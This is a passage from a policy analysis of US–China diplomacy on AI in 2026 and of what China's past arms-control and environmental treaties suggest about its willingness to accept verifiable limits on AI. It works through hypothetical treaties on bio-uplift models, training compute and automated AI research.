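The United States did not reject all international control. The day before, Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspectors. The United States objects to international bodies that govern AI, which leaves room for treaties on particular dangers that AI makes worse.

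When the Council returned to the subject in September 2026, the American representative again rejected global governance of AI. China's position had hardly changed either. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, again advocated a central role for the UN in AI governance that month, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Outside the Council, though, China and the United States agreed by the end of the month to talk to each other about AI. António Guterres had been urging them to do so, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

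### Human control over nuclear weapons

The talks of 2026 had a precedent in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. In May 2024, American officials had publicly asked China and Russia for such a pledge, which the United States, Britain and France had already made.

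The statement is more specific than anything in the Initiative because it identifies a decision that no machine may make, but it still limits only how AI is used. Either country may build an AI system capable of running a nuclear war, and may use AI to interpret radar data, assess the threat and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. A president who had only a few minutes to judge a machine's warning, and in practice could only follow its recommendation, would still satisfy the rule.

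It is also not a treaty. No legislature ratified it, either government can abandon it without notice, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. Verification would be extremely difficult because foreign experts would have to examine the software inside each country's most secret systems.

The two leaders could agree because the rule required them to give up almost nothing. Xi chairs the commission that controls China's nuclear weapons, and a machine able to launch them would reduce his authority. A ban on models that can break into well-defended networks would be a much greater sacrifice, because both countries' intelligence services want such models and many companies want the same capabilities to find flaws in their own software. The Lima statement therefore shows that Beijing will name a specific limit on AI together with Washington, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept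 a limit on capabilities it wants.

### An incident channel with two names

Earlier talks between the two countries about AI in general had gone badly. In Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides held no second round under Biden.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip controls this time, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Sedensky (2026) quotes him in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

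Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". This is an odd place to discuss AI safety, since trade officials know about tariffs and chips rather than models that escape control. However, the same officials argue about export controls, and a Chinese negotiator might hope to exchange progress on AI safety for relief from those controls.

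Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. They agreed on a channel for AI incidents and, separately, a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November. The Greek site InfoCom noted that they did not settle which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

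China and the United States used different names for their AI dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he told reporters, "it means it's fake". The Chinese statement, as The Express Tribune reported it that September, called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. When asked about the difference, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could keep discussing terms as the technology develops, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

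AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, which many of them want to prohibit. The Trump administration uses the word for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. This difference is mostly harmless, but it could confuse anyone who tries to turn the talks into a rule. An agreement to manage the risks of "super intelligence" does not show that the two governments are discussing the kind of system that the scientists fear. The Chinese word *anquan* is also ambiguous, because it can mean either "safety" or "security".

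Trump was frank about the limits of the deal on the day Xi returned to Beijing, saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". Chinese officials have long suspected that American proposals are likewise meant to stop China's progress.

Bessent was more specific about what the two sides might discuss. According to Yeni Şafak, he mentioned protocols for autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These subjects overlap heavily with the IDAIS red lines. Neither government gains from these dangers, whereas each wants cyber abilities for itself.

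### Shenzhen, November 2026

By mid-November the incident channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing people who spoke to Reuters, reports that messages passed between senior officials who knew one another. That may be enough in a slow crisis, but it is less reassuring if an AI agent from one country attacks the other's hospitals outside working hours and the officials have to find out whether anyone ordered it.

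In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could provide the threshold for a capability limit, even if the two sides had met only to exchange information.

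In the following days Washington gave Beijing two reasons to doubt its intentions. The State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, had signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains and prevent the smuggling of sensitive technology. Then on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration with its usual objection to what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings", and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip restrictions.

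Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The phrase comes almost word for word from the Initiative, in which China had suggested the same goal to all countries three years earlier. Xi was now asking for it directly from the United States, the country whose agreement matters most.

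The next day Bessent claimed a more definite result, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

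If he was right, Beijing and Washington had extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to a large part of warfare. But the Chinese account contains nothing on military AI, and no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Lima both governments had published the same commitment, but the only source for this understanding is an American minister.

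Bessent's two phrases also describe different rules. A ban on autonomy in "any" military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target, while a ban for "major" actions might cover only the start of a campaign. Neither government has explained which it means or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Both armed forces want more AI. Liao said that China's military has sought AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and in September the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

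Trump's own remarks in Shenzhen were mixed. He told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The two remarks are consistent if Trump refuses rules from international organisations but is willing, up to a point, to make some with Xi. In that case, the United States will not accept rules made through the UN while he is president, but it might agree to limited ones directly with China.

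The three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin that followed produced an agreement to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The summary does not mention AI. That dialogue would be a natural place to turn the Lima statement into a firmer commitment and to bring in Russia, which was not a party to it.

### The case for a deal between two powers

A bilateral limit would offer China several advantages. It would bind American companies, which a Chinese law or a WAICO guideline cannot do. It would also fit China's idea of sovereignty better than most UN procedures, because Chinese negotiators could refuse any wording they disliked and no majority of other states could outvote them later. Two governments that both have secrets to protect may also find it easier than 193 states would to agree on who may inspect what. And the United States has said repeatedly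 that it will not accept limits from the UN, so a government that wants to restrain American laboratories needs Washington's agreement.

Talks between the first and second AI powers also bring China prestige, because they give it the equal standing that American chip rules deny. Chinese officials describe the relationship as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, sees a more practical motive. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, she calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping export controls from escalating. On this reading, Beijing values the AI talks partly because they give Trump a reason to restrain his more hawkish officials.

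That motive could help or hinder a limit on AI capabilities. China might accept a ceiling on dangerous models in return for access to better chips. It might equally continue friendly talks without accepting a limit, because the talks alone protect it from new controls. The first weeks give little hope of either, since the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the presidents met.

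The United States has a simpler reason to hold back. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC, and he called American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country that believes it is a year ahead has little to gain from a limit on AI capabilities unless it fears the technology more than it fears its rival. So far neither government has offered to let the other see inside its laboratories.

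### The conflict with equal rights and the UN

China has told developing countries since 2023 that all states have an equal right to develop AI and that small groups should not make the rules. A limit negotiated by the Chinese and American presidents would be a rule made by only two countries. The governments of Brazil or Kenya could fairly ask why China and the United States should decide which models the world may have if it was wrong for the G7 to write principles without them.

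In September, Guo responded by calling the talks with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, while also asking for a central UN role. These positions are consistent if the two powers restrict only their own companies, since that takes no right away from other countries. Brazil, for example, would be as free to build a dangerous model as before, though it would remain unlikely to do so. But to make the limit last, the two powers would have to stop other countries from building what they have given up, by controlling who gets advanced chips or open models. China would then be helping to run the kind of technology barrier it has condemned for years.

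A bilateral rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would cause problems even sooner. The Daily Jagran reports that at the 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group's members. The rule would withhold part of that offer from them. China could reduce the effect on these partners by continuing to publish safer models and by telling them about the rule in advance.

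Other governments may mind less than the principle suggests, since many already deal with both China and the United States. Australia signed the American-led supply chain declaration and within days agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and the American coalition Pax Silica, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. But they would resent a permanent rule about their own future that they had no part in making.

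A deal between two leaders is also fragile. Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor could quickly drop an unwritten understanding. A treaty open to other states would take longer to negotiate but be harder to abandon. The two governments could start with a narrow promise, such as not releasing a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, and publish the test they use. Other countries could then check the test, debate it at the UN and join if they found it fair. China would still have to tell the Group of 77 that it had written the first draft with the United States.

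## Treaties in which China has accepted limits

China has already accepted binding limits in fields other than AI. It has joined treaties that forbid it to make certain chemicals and weapons, and it has let international inspectors into its factories hundreds of times. Its diplomats appealed to sovereignty and development in those negotiations too, usually to get better terms. This section describes what they obtained and gave up in five treaties.

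| Treaty | Main duty | How others check | What China sought or obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (joined 1991) | Phase out listed chemicals by set dates | Yearly data, and proof of progress before payment | A ten-year delay, a fund, technology |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1992) | Not to help others get nuclear weapons; to negotiate on disarmament | Inspections, in China only at sites it offers | Status as one of five nuclear powers |
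| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | No chemical weapons | Declarations, routine and challenge inspections | A right to peaceful chemistry; Japan's duty to destroy weapons it left in China |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (signed 1996, not ratified) | No nuclear explosions | Sensors now, on-site inspections once in force | A higher bar for inspections; a possible later review of civilian explosions |
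| Paris Agreement (2016) | Set climate targets and report on them | Common reporting and expert review | Its own choice of target; a clause on sovereignty |

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It requires rich and poor countries to reach the same end point but gives poor countries more time, so it is a good test of whether a government that puts development first can accept a limit.

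The original wording of UNEP's *Article 5* allowed a developing country to delay its cuts by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs" if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. Richer countries promised to "facilitate" subsidies and access to substitutes but named no sum.

China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe a dispute between ministries over whether to join. The planning commission thought the treaty would constrain economic progress, and the chemical industry ministry feared for factories that had only just opened. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the treaty banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. The ministries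 agreed that China would sign only once the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund, and in London in June 1990 the parties created one. It was to have as much as 240 million dollars over three years, according to Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990), which also reported that China announced its intention to join a day before India did. China deposited its accession on 14 June 1991. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) records that the fund would need to rise to 200 million dollars as a result. (The larger figure assumed that India would join too.)

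India had objected more strongly on principle. Indian officials saw a threat to their sovereignty and feared "green imperialism", since they might come to depend on foreign substitutes (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). India still joined, because it wanted the aid and feared the trade ban.

The London bargain also made the duty partly conditional. Under the present text of UNEP's *Article 5*, poorer countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology they receive. A country that cannot comply because this aid has fallen short may notify the secretariat. The other countries then may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

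The per-person threshold left China a lot of room. With about 1.2 billion people in the mid-1990s, China could have consumed roughly 360,000 tonnes a year and stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. Zhao and Ortolano report that it still counted as a developing country even though it had become the world's largest producer by 1996 and accounted for 34 per cent of output the following year. China missed its own voluntary target for 1996 but met the treaty's mandatory freeze on CFCs in 1999.

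Later payments came with stricter conditions. In 2013 the Multilateral Fund committed up to 385 million dollars to end China's production of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, by 2030. Factories taking the money could not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other products, a use the treaty does not control (IISD, 2013). The first stage was worth 95 million dollars, and the fund would verify progress before paying more (UNEP, 2013). The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that it had allocated 4.5 billion dollars across 144 countries by June 2026.

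China's record includes one serious lapse. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2013, although the Montreal Protocol's phase-out had ended in 2010. Official production figures had not revealed the problem. Other countries learned of it because the gas drifted across the sea to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, where air samples later allowed scientists to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions from eastern China fell back to their earlier level by 2019, after the Chinese government and industry took action.

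The trade ban is awkward for China's present position on AI. Its diplomats condemn exclusive groups and coercive measures, yet China joined this treaty once the terms were good enough, partly because the ban had closed members' markets to outsiders.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. China ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. Governments declare their relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them to check the declarations. China's foreign ministry praises this "stringent verification regime".

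The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports that China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other state, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. The government presents these figures as proof of good conduct. They also show that sovereignty, as Beijing practises it, allows foreign inspectors into civilian factories.

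Routine inspections cover sites that a government has declared. The Convention also lets a member demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how China would react to one.

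The treaty protects the host's secrets through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons. It may let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of giving them access to every room, and may restrict chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It must try to show by other means that anything it has hidden does not breach the treaty.

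China also secured recognition of peaceful uses in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permitted purposes for toxic chemicals include industry, farming, research and medicine, according to a summary on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls such use an "inalienable right" under Article XI in its *Position Paper on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2023). In its 2025 white paper, China still objects to "excessive restrictions" on developing countries' access to materials and equipment. The guarantee gave China an argument against export controls but did not end them.

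A separate provision benefits China directly by requiring Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. According to the white paper, Japan has missed four deadlines.

China's strong language about sovereignty is a poor guide to what it will let inspectors do. Its diplomats talk about sovereignty in the OPCW as much as anywhere else. In a statement to the organisation, China (2026) accused Japan's prime minister of crossing "the red line of China's sovereignty" over Taiwan, and in a position paper its Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that members were voting too often instead of seeking consensus. Yet the government takes pride in the number of inspections its factories have received.

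### Two nuclear treaties, one unequal and one unfinished

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two groups. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their nuclear weapons but must negotiate on disarmament. All others must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. China tested a bomb in 1964, which put it in the first group.

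For more than two decades, China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. It joined in 1992 even though the treaty's unequal terms had not changed, and IAEA inspectors visit only the civilian sites in China that its government has offered. This is strong evidence that China can accept unequal duties when they favor it, but much weaker evidence that it would accept an unequal AI treaty drafted while the United States was ahead.

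*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI institutions based on the IAEA and the NPT. An AI version of the NPT that let China and the United States keep the strongest models, while all other countries promised not to build them, might suit Beijing's interests. But it would contradict what China has told developing countries about equal rights, unless those countries received a good deal in return.

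China gave up more by accepting the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, which makes it hard to develop new types of warhead. China had carried out 45 tests when it stopped in July 1996, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000, so the treaty would preserve an American advantage in test data. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls China's acceptance a "watershed in its arms control policy".

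During the talks, China asked for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for digging canals or freeing natural gas. It suggested "rigorous authorisation and verification procedures" for them, the Acronym Institute reported. Most other countries refused, because such an explosion can provide much the same data as a weapons test. Canada rejected the concept itself, according to the Conference on Disarmament record for June 1996. China settled for a clause allowing a conference to consider the idea after ten years if any party asks, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains.

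CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* lists potential abuse of on-site inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm late in the test-ban talks. Chinese officials had a recent grievance, because in 1993 the United States had accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying chemicals for weapons to Iran, and a search in a Saudi port found none. The negotiators agreed that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. When China signed, it declared that it opposed any infringement of its sovereignty through spying in the name of verification.

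China has announced no test since then, but it has not ratified the treaty, although in *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010) its Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised to "continue to promote the ratification". The monitoring network of seismometers and other sensors is already running, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. China's other firm demand was that the treaty bind the states capable of testing, and the final text requires 44 named countries to ratify it before it enters into force. Beijing's insistence that its rivals be bound is reasonable in itself, but here it helped produce a treaty that any one of those 44 governments can keep from entering into force.

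### Paris, where the duty itself is weak

The Paris Agreement repeats the UN climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in the light of different national circumstances" (Centre for International Law, *2015 Paris Agreement*, 2015). Each government must submit a climate target of its own choosing and report on it, but has no legal duty to meet it. According to a United Nations legal note, only developed countries have financial obligations.

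Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires reporting to be done in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty" (text published by IGES, a Japanese research institute), and it gives flexibility to developing countries that need it. CIEP (2021), a Dutch energy think tank, found that China led a group of developing countries that wanted to weaken the reporting rules further "in the name of differentiation".

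China and the United States both wanted a weak duty in the Paris Agreement. American negotiators preferred targets without legal force because a treaty with binding ones would have needed the Senate's approval. Article 13 of the agreement calls for "non-intrusive" review, which would not work in an AI treaty. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and from satellites, but a non-intrusive inspector could not find out what the chips in a data centre had been computing.

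### What made the limits acceptable

In the stricter treaties, Chinese negotiators bargained mostly over dates, money, permitted uses and inspectors' rights. They did not ask for a right to keep chemical weapons or to make CFCs indefinitely. Delayed duties, funds and guarantees of peaceful use addressed concerns about development, while managed access and high thresholds for inspections addressed concerns about sovereignty. These concessions left the central prohibition in place. The Paris Agreement's negotiators gave up the binding target, so it is the precedent that supporters of capability limits should most want to avoid.

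China would accept limits on AI less easily than its treaty record suggests. It had little use for chemical weapons by 1997, when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid for most of its switch to new refrigerants. Advanced AI matters far more to China's economy and military than chemical weapons or the old refrigerants did.

### Specimen 1: no release of models that help with biological weapons

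Imagine a treaty that forbids the release of any AI model that gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. Negotiators could define "substantial" by an experiment. Two groups of beginners would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, one with the model and one with only the internet. The treaty might forbid release if twice as many people succeeded with the model. (The factor of two is invented.)

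China would probably find this the easiest of the three limits to accept. It has belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1984 and has supported adding inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. The limit restricts release, so a government could keep such a model for its own defensive research. That makes agreement more likely, but someone could still steal the model.

A ten-year delay for developing countries would defeat the ban, because a single release from any country would make the model available to everyone. A fund would be more useful, and could pay for testing laboratories in poorer countries and for access to safer models. The treaty could also guarantee peaceful use by letting vaccine researchers use a withheld model under supervision in the developer's data centre.

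Inspectors would have to test the model with its refusals removed, but they would not need to take the weights away. Each side could bring secret questions, run them on an isolated computer in the developer's building and report only whether the model had passed. Chemical inspectors follow a similar rule and report only whether a listed substance is present. However, a good list of questions is a partial guide to making a weapon, and the inspectors could not be sure that their hosts had kept no copy.

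Breaches that involve publishing a model's weights would be easy to catch, because every other government could download and test them. Secret transfers to an ally or a favoured company would be much harder to detect.

### Specimen 2: a ceiling on training compute

A second treaty could forbid any training run above a fixed number of calculations. Montreal's drafters would probably have given countries with few AI chips per person more time to comply. The example below follows their method. Its numbers are invented, except that country A has five times as many chips as country B, which is roughly the ratio the UN's Scientific Panel gives for American and Chinese supercomputing power.

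Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ operations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip can perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Countries with fewer than 5 chips per 1,000 people may delay the ceiling for ten years.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 350 million | 1,400 million | 200 million |
| AI chips | 20 million | 4 million | 20,000 |
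| Chips per 1,000 people | 57 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Largest possible run in 100 days | 69 times the ceiling | 14 times the ceiling | 0.07 times the ceiling |
| Right to a ten-year delay | No | Yes | Yes |

The delay defeats the purpose of the treaty, because for ten years B could train models far beyond the ceiling while A could not. B is the world's second AI power, but it qualifies for the delay because its large population puts it below the per-person threshold, just as China's did under the Montreal Protocol. C gains nothing from the delay at first, because all its chips together could not reach the ceiling in 100 days.

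If better methods cut the calculations needed to reach the same abilities by two-thirds each year, the ceiling would have to fall just as fast to hold abilities steady. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, and C could then exceed it with its 20,000 chips. A tonne of CFCs made ten years late does no more harm than one made earlier, but a ten-year delay on AI would let ever smaller countries build what the treaty forbids.

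A better design would apply the ceiling to everyone from the first day. If A's largest run so far used 10²⁷ operations and B's used 3.3 × 10²⁶, a ceiling set at A's level would let B triple the size of its runs at once, while A could not increase its own. A year later the ceiling would have fallen to B's old level, but better methods would let a run of that size match A's earlier best. B would catch up with A, and neither could go further. This comes close to China's "equal rules", though it would be much less attractive to A.

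The fund would work more or less as it does under the Montreal Protocol. If C had to spend 50 million dollars over five years to monitor its data centres, the fund would pay it 10 million a year, holding back each payment after the first until inspectors had confirmed C's compliance.

B would want chips more than money. Pfluger doubts that the Montreal Protocol can serve as a template. He argues that it succeeded because clear payments and a credible threat of sanctions changed China's and India's calculations, and he expects few other problems to allow both. A could offer chips and threaten to withhold them, so both conditions seem to hold. But every chip A sold to B would also help B exceed the ceiling if the treaty collapsed, whereas a new refrigerant did not help China make more CFCs. A might sell chips only for data centres under permanent monitoring, and B would have to decide whether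 it could tolerate that dependence.

### What inspectors of a ceiling would need to see

With the same invented numbers, a training run at the ceiling needs about 290,000 chips for 100 days. That is 7 per cent of B's chips but only 1.5 per cent of A's, so inspectors would have to account for almost every chip in A. If China resembles B, it would need a more exact count of American chips than the Americans would need of Chinese ones. Three years later, about 11,000 chips would be enough to breach the ceiling.

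Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using information from companies that supply data centres, satellite and infrared images, and inspections for undeclared clusters. Data centres also need specialised equipment besides chips, so purchases of unusual cooling or power systems may reveal a site that a government has not declared. For sites under construction, the paper proposes a method from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

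Inspectors would then have to know what the chips had done. Cameras could show that nobody had removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests trial inspections of only the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Chinese officials already know this form of managed access from chemical plants. The inspectors would still need trustworthy records of how long each training run lasted and how many chips it used, but not the data or the finished model.

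Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal methods of verifying an AI agreement are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. Relying on access makes a treaty possible sooner but also more intrusive. Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms control for years, until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the early 1970s to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Satellites could count missile silos. They can also find a data centre, and its heat may show that it is busy, but they cannot easily distinguish a forbidden training run from a chatbot serving customers.

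China would probably object most to searches for undeclared clusters, which resemble challenge inspections. A voting rule like the one in the test ban treaty might help, provided that neither China nor the United States could block a search on its own. The chip dispute adds another difficulty, because a full declaration would reveal any American chips that had reached China illegally. Beijing would be unlikely to make one unless Washington promised not to punish the companies that held them.

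Developers can also spread training over many smaller data centres, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as a growing challenge. Inspectors who watched only the largest clusters would miss such a run. Watching every small cluster would take them into universities, hospitals and banks, and put those institutions' secrets at risk as well as those of AI companies.

### Specimen 3: a pause on automated AI research

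The third limit would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems by designing, running and interpreting experiments with little human involvement. Researchers fear that each generation of systems could speed up work on the next until nobody understood the results. China's demand for constant human control fits this limit well, and the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a similar red line on self-improvement.

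The threshold is much harder to define than a limit on the number of calculations. Programmers use AI to write code every day, and no sensible treaty would forbid that. A workable rule might require a named person to approve each training run and each change to the training method. A laboratory could comply by having one engineer approve a thousand requests a day, too many to review carefully, so the rule would also need to limit how many each person could approve.

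To check compliance, inspectors would need records of who or what had proposed each experiment, written the code and judged the result. These records are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but inspectors could ask for a random sample with the technical details redacted. A dishonest developer could keep a second, false set of records. Inspectors would also need to interview employees in private, which is difficult anywhere and especially in a country where an employee who talked to foreigners might be arrested.

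Managed access helps less here than in a chemical plant. An inspector can confirm that a sealed tank contains no nerve agent without learning how the factory makes its paint, but may have to understand an experiment to tell whether a person designed it.

A pause on automated AI research could more easily include a guarantee of peaceful use, because automated research on medicines, crops or batteries could continue. A delay before the pause took effect would be dangerous. China finished its nuclear tests before it signed the test ban in 1996, and a laboratory given two years' grace would have a strong incentive to finish automating its research in that time. Whichever country was behind would also complain that the pause preserved the other's lead. China accepted a similar disadvantage when it signed the test ban, but it already had working warheads, and it has never ratified the treaty.

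### Where the comparison with chemicals and warheads fails

China could give up CFCs because other chemicals cool a refrigerator just as well. Many dangerous AI abilities have no such substitute, because a model too weak to attack a power company would also be worse at helping the company find flaws in its own software. A fund that pays for licences or laboratories cannot fully compensate a government for giving up an advantage that it believes will decide its economic or military future.

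Outsiders can often detect breaches of the older treaties from physical traces. Air samplers in South Korea picked up CFC-11 emissions from China, and seismometers can register an underground nuclear explosion from other continents. A forbidden training run uses a lot of electricity but leaves no distinctive trace abroad. An AI treaty would therefore depend much more on access inside the country, the kind of monitoring that raises China's greatest concern about sovereignty.

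Destroying an AI model is also harder to verify than destroying chemical weapons. Inspectors can watch workers burn a tank of mustard gas, but watching an engineer delete a model doesn't show whether copies remain elsewhere. Limits on building a dangerous model are therefore easier to enforce than orders to destroy one, but they have to be in force before the model exists. China's foreign ministry says negotiations lasted 24 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and China joined the Montreal Protocol almost four years after other governments had agreed it. The other parties to the Protocol could make up for that delay with a larger fund and faster cuts, but governments would have no way to recall an AI model that someone published during a similar delay.
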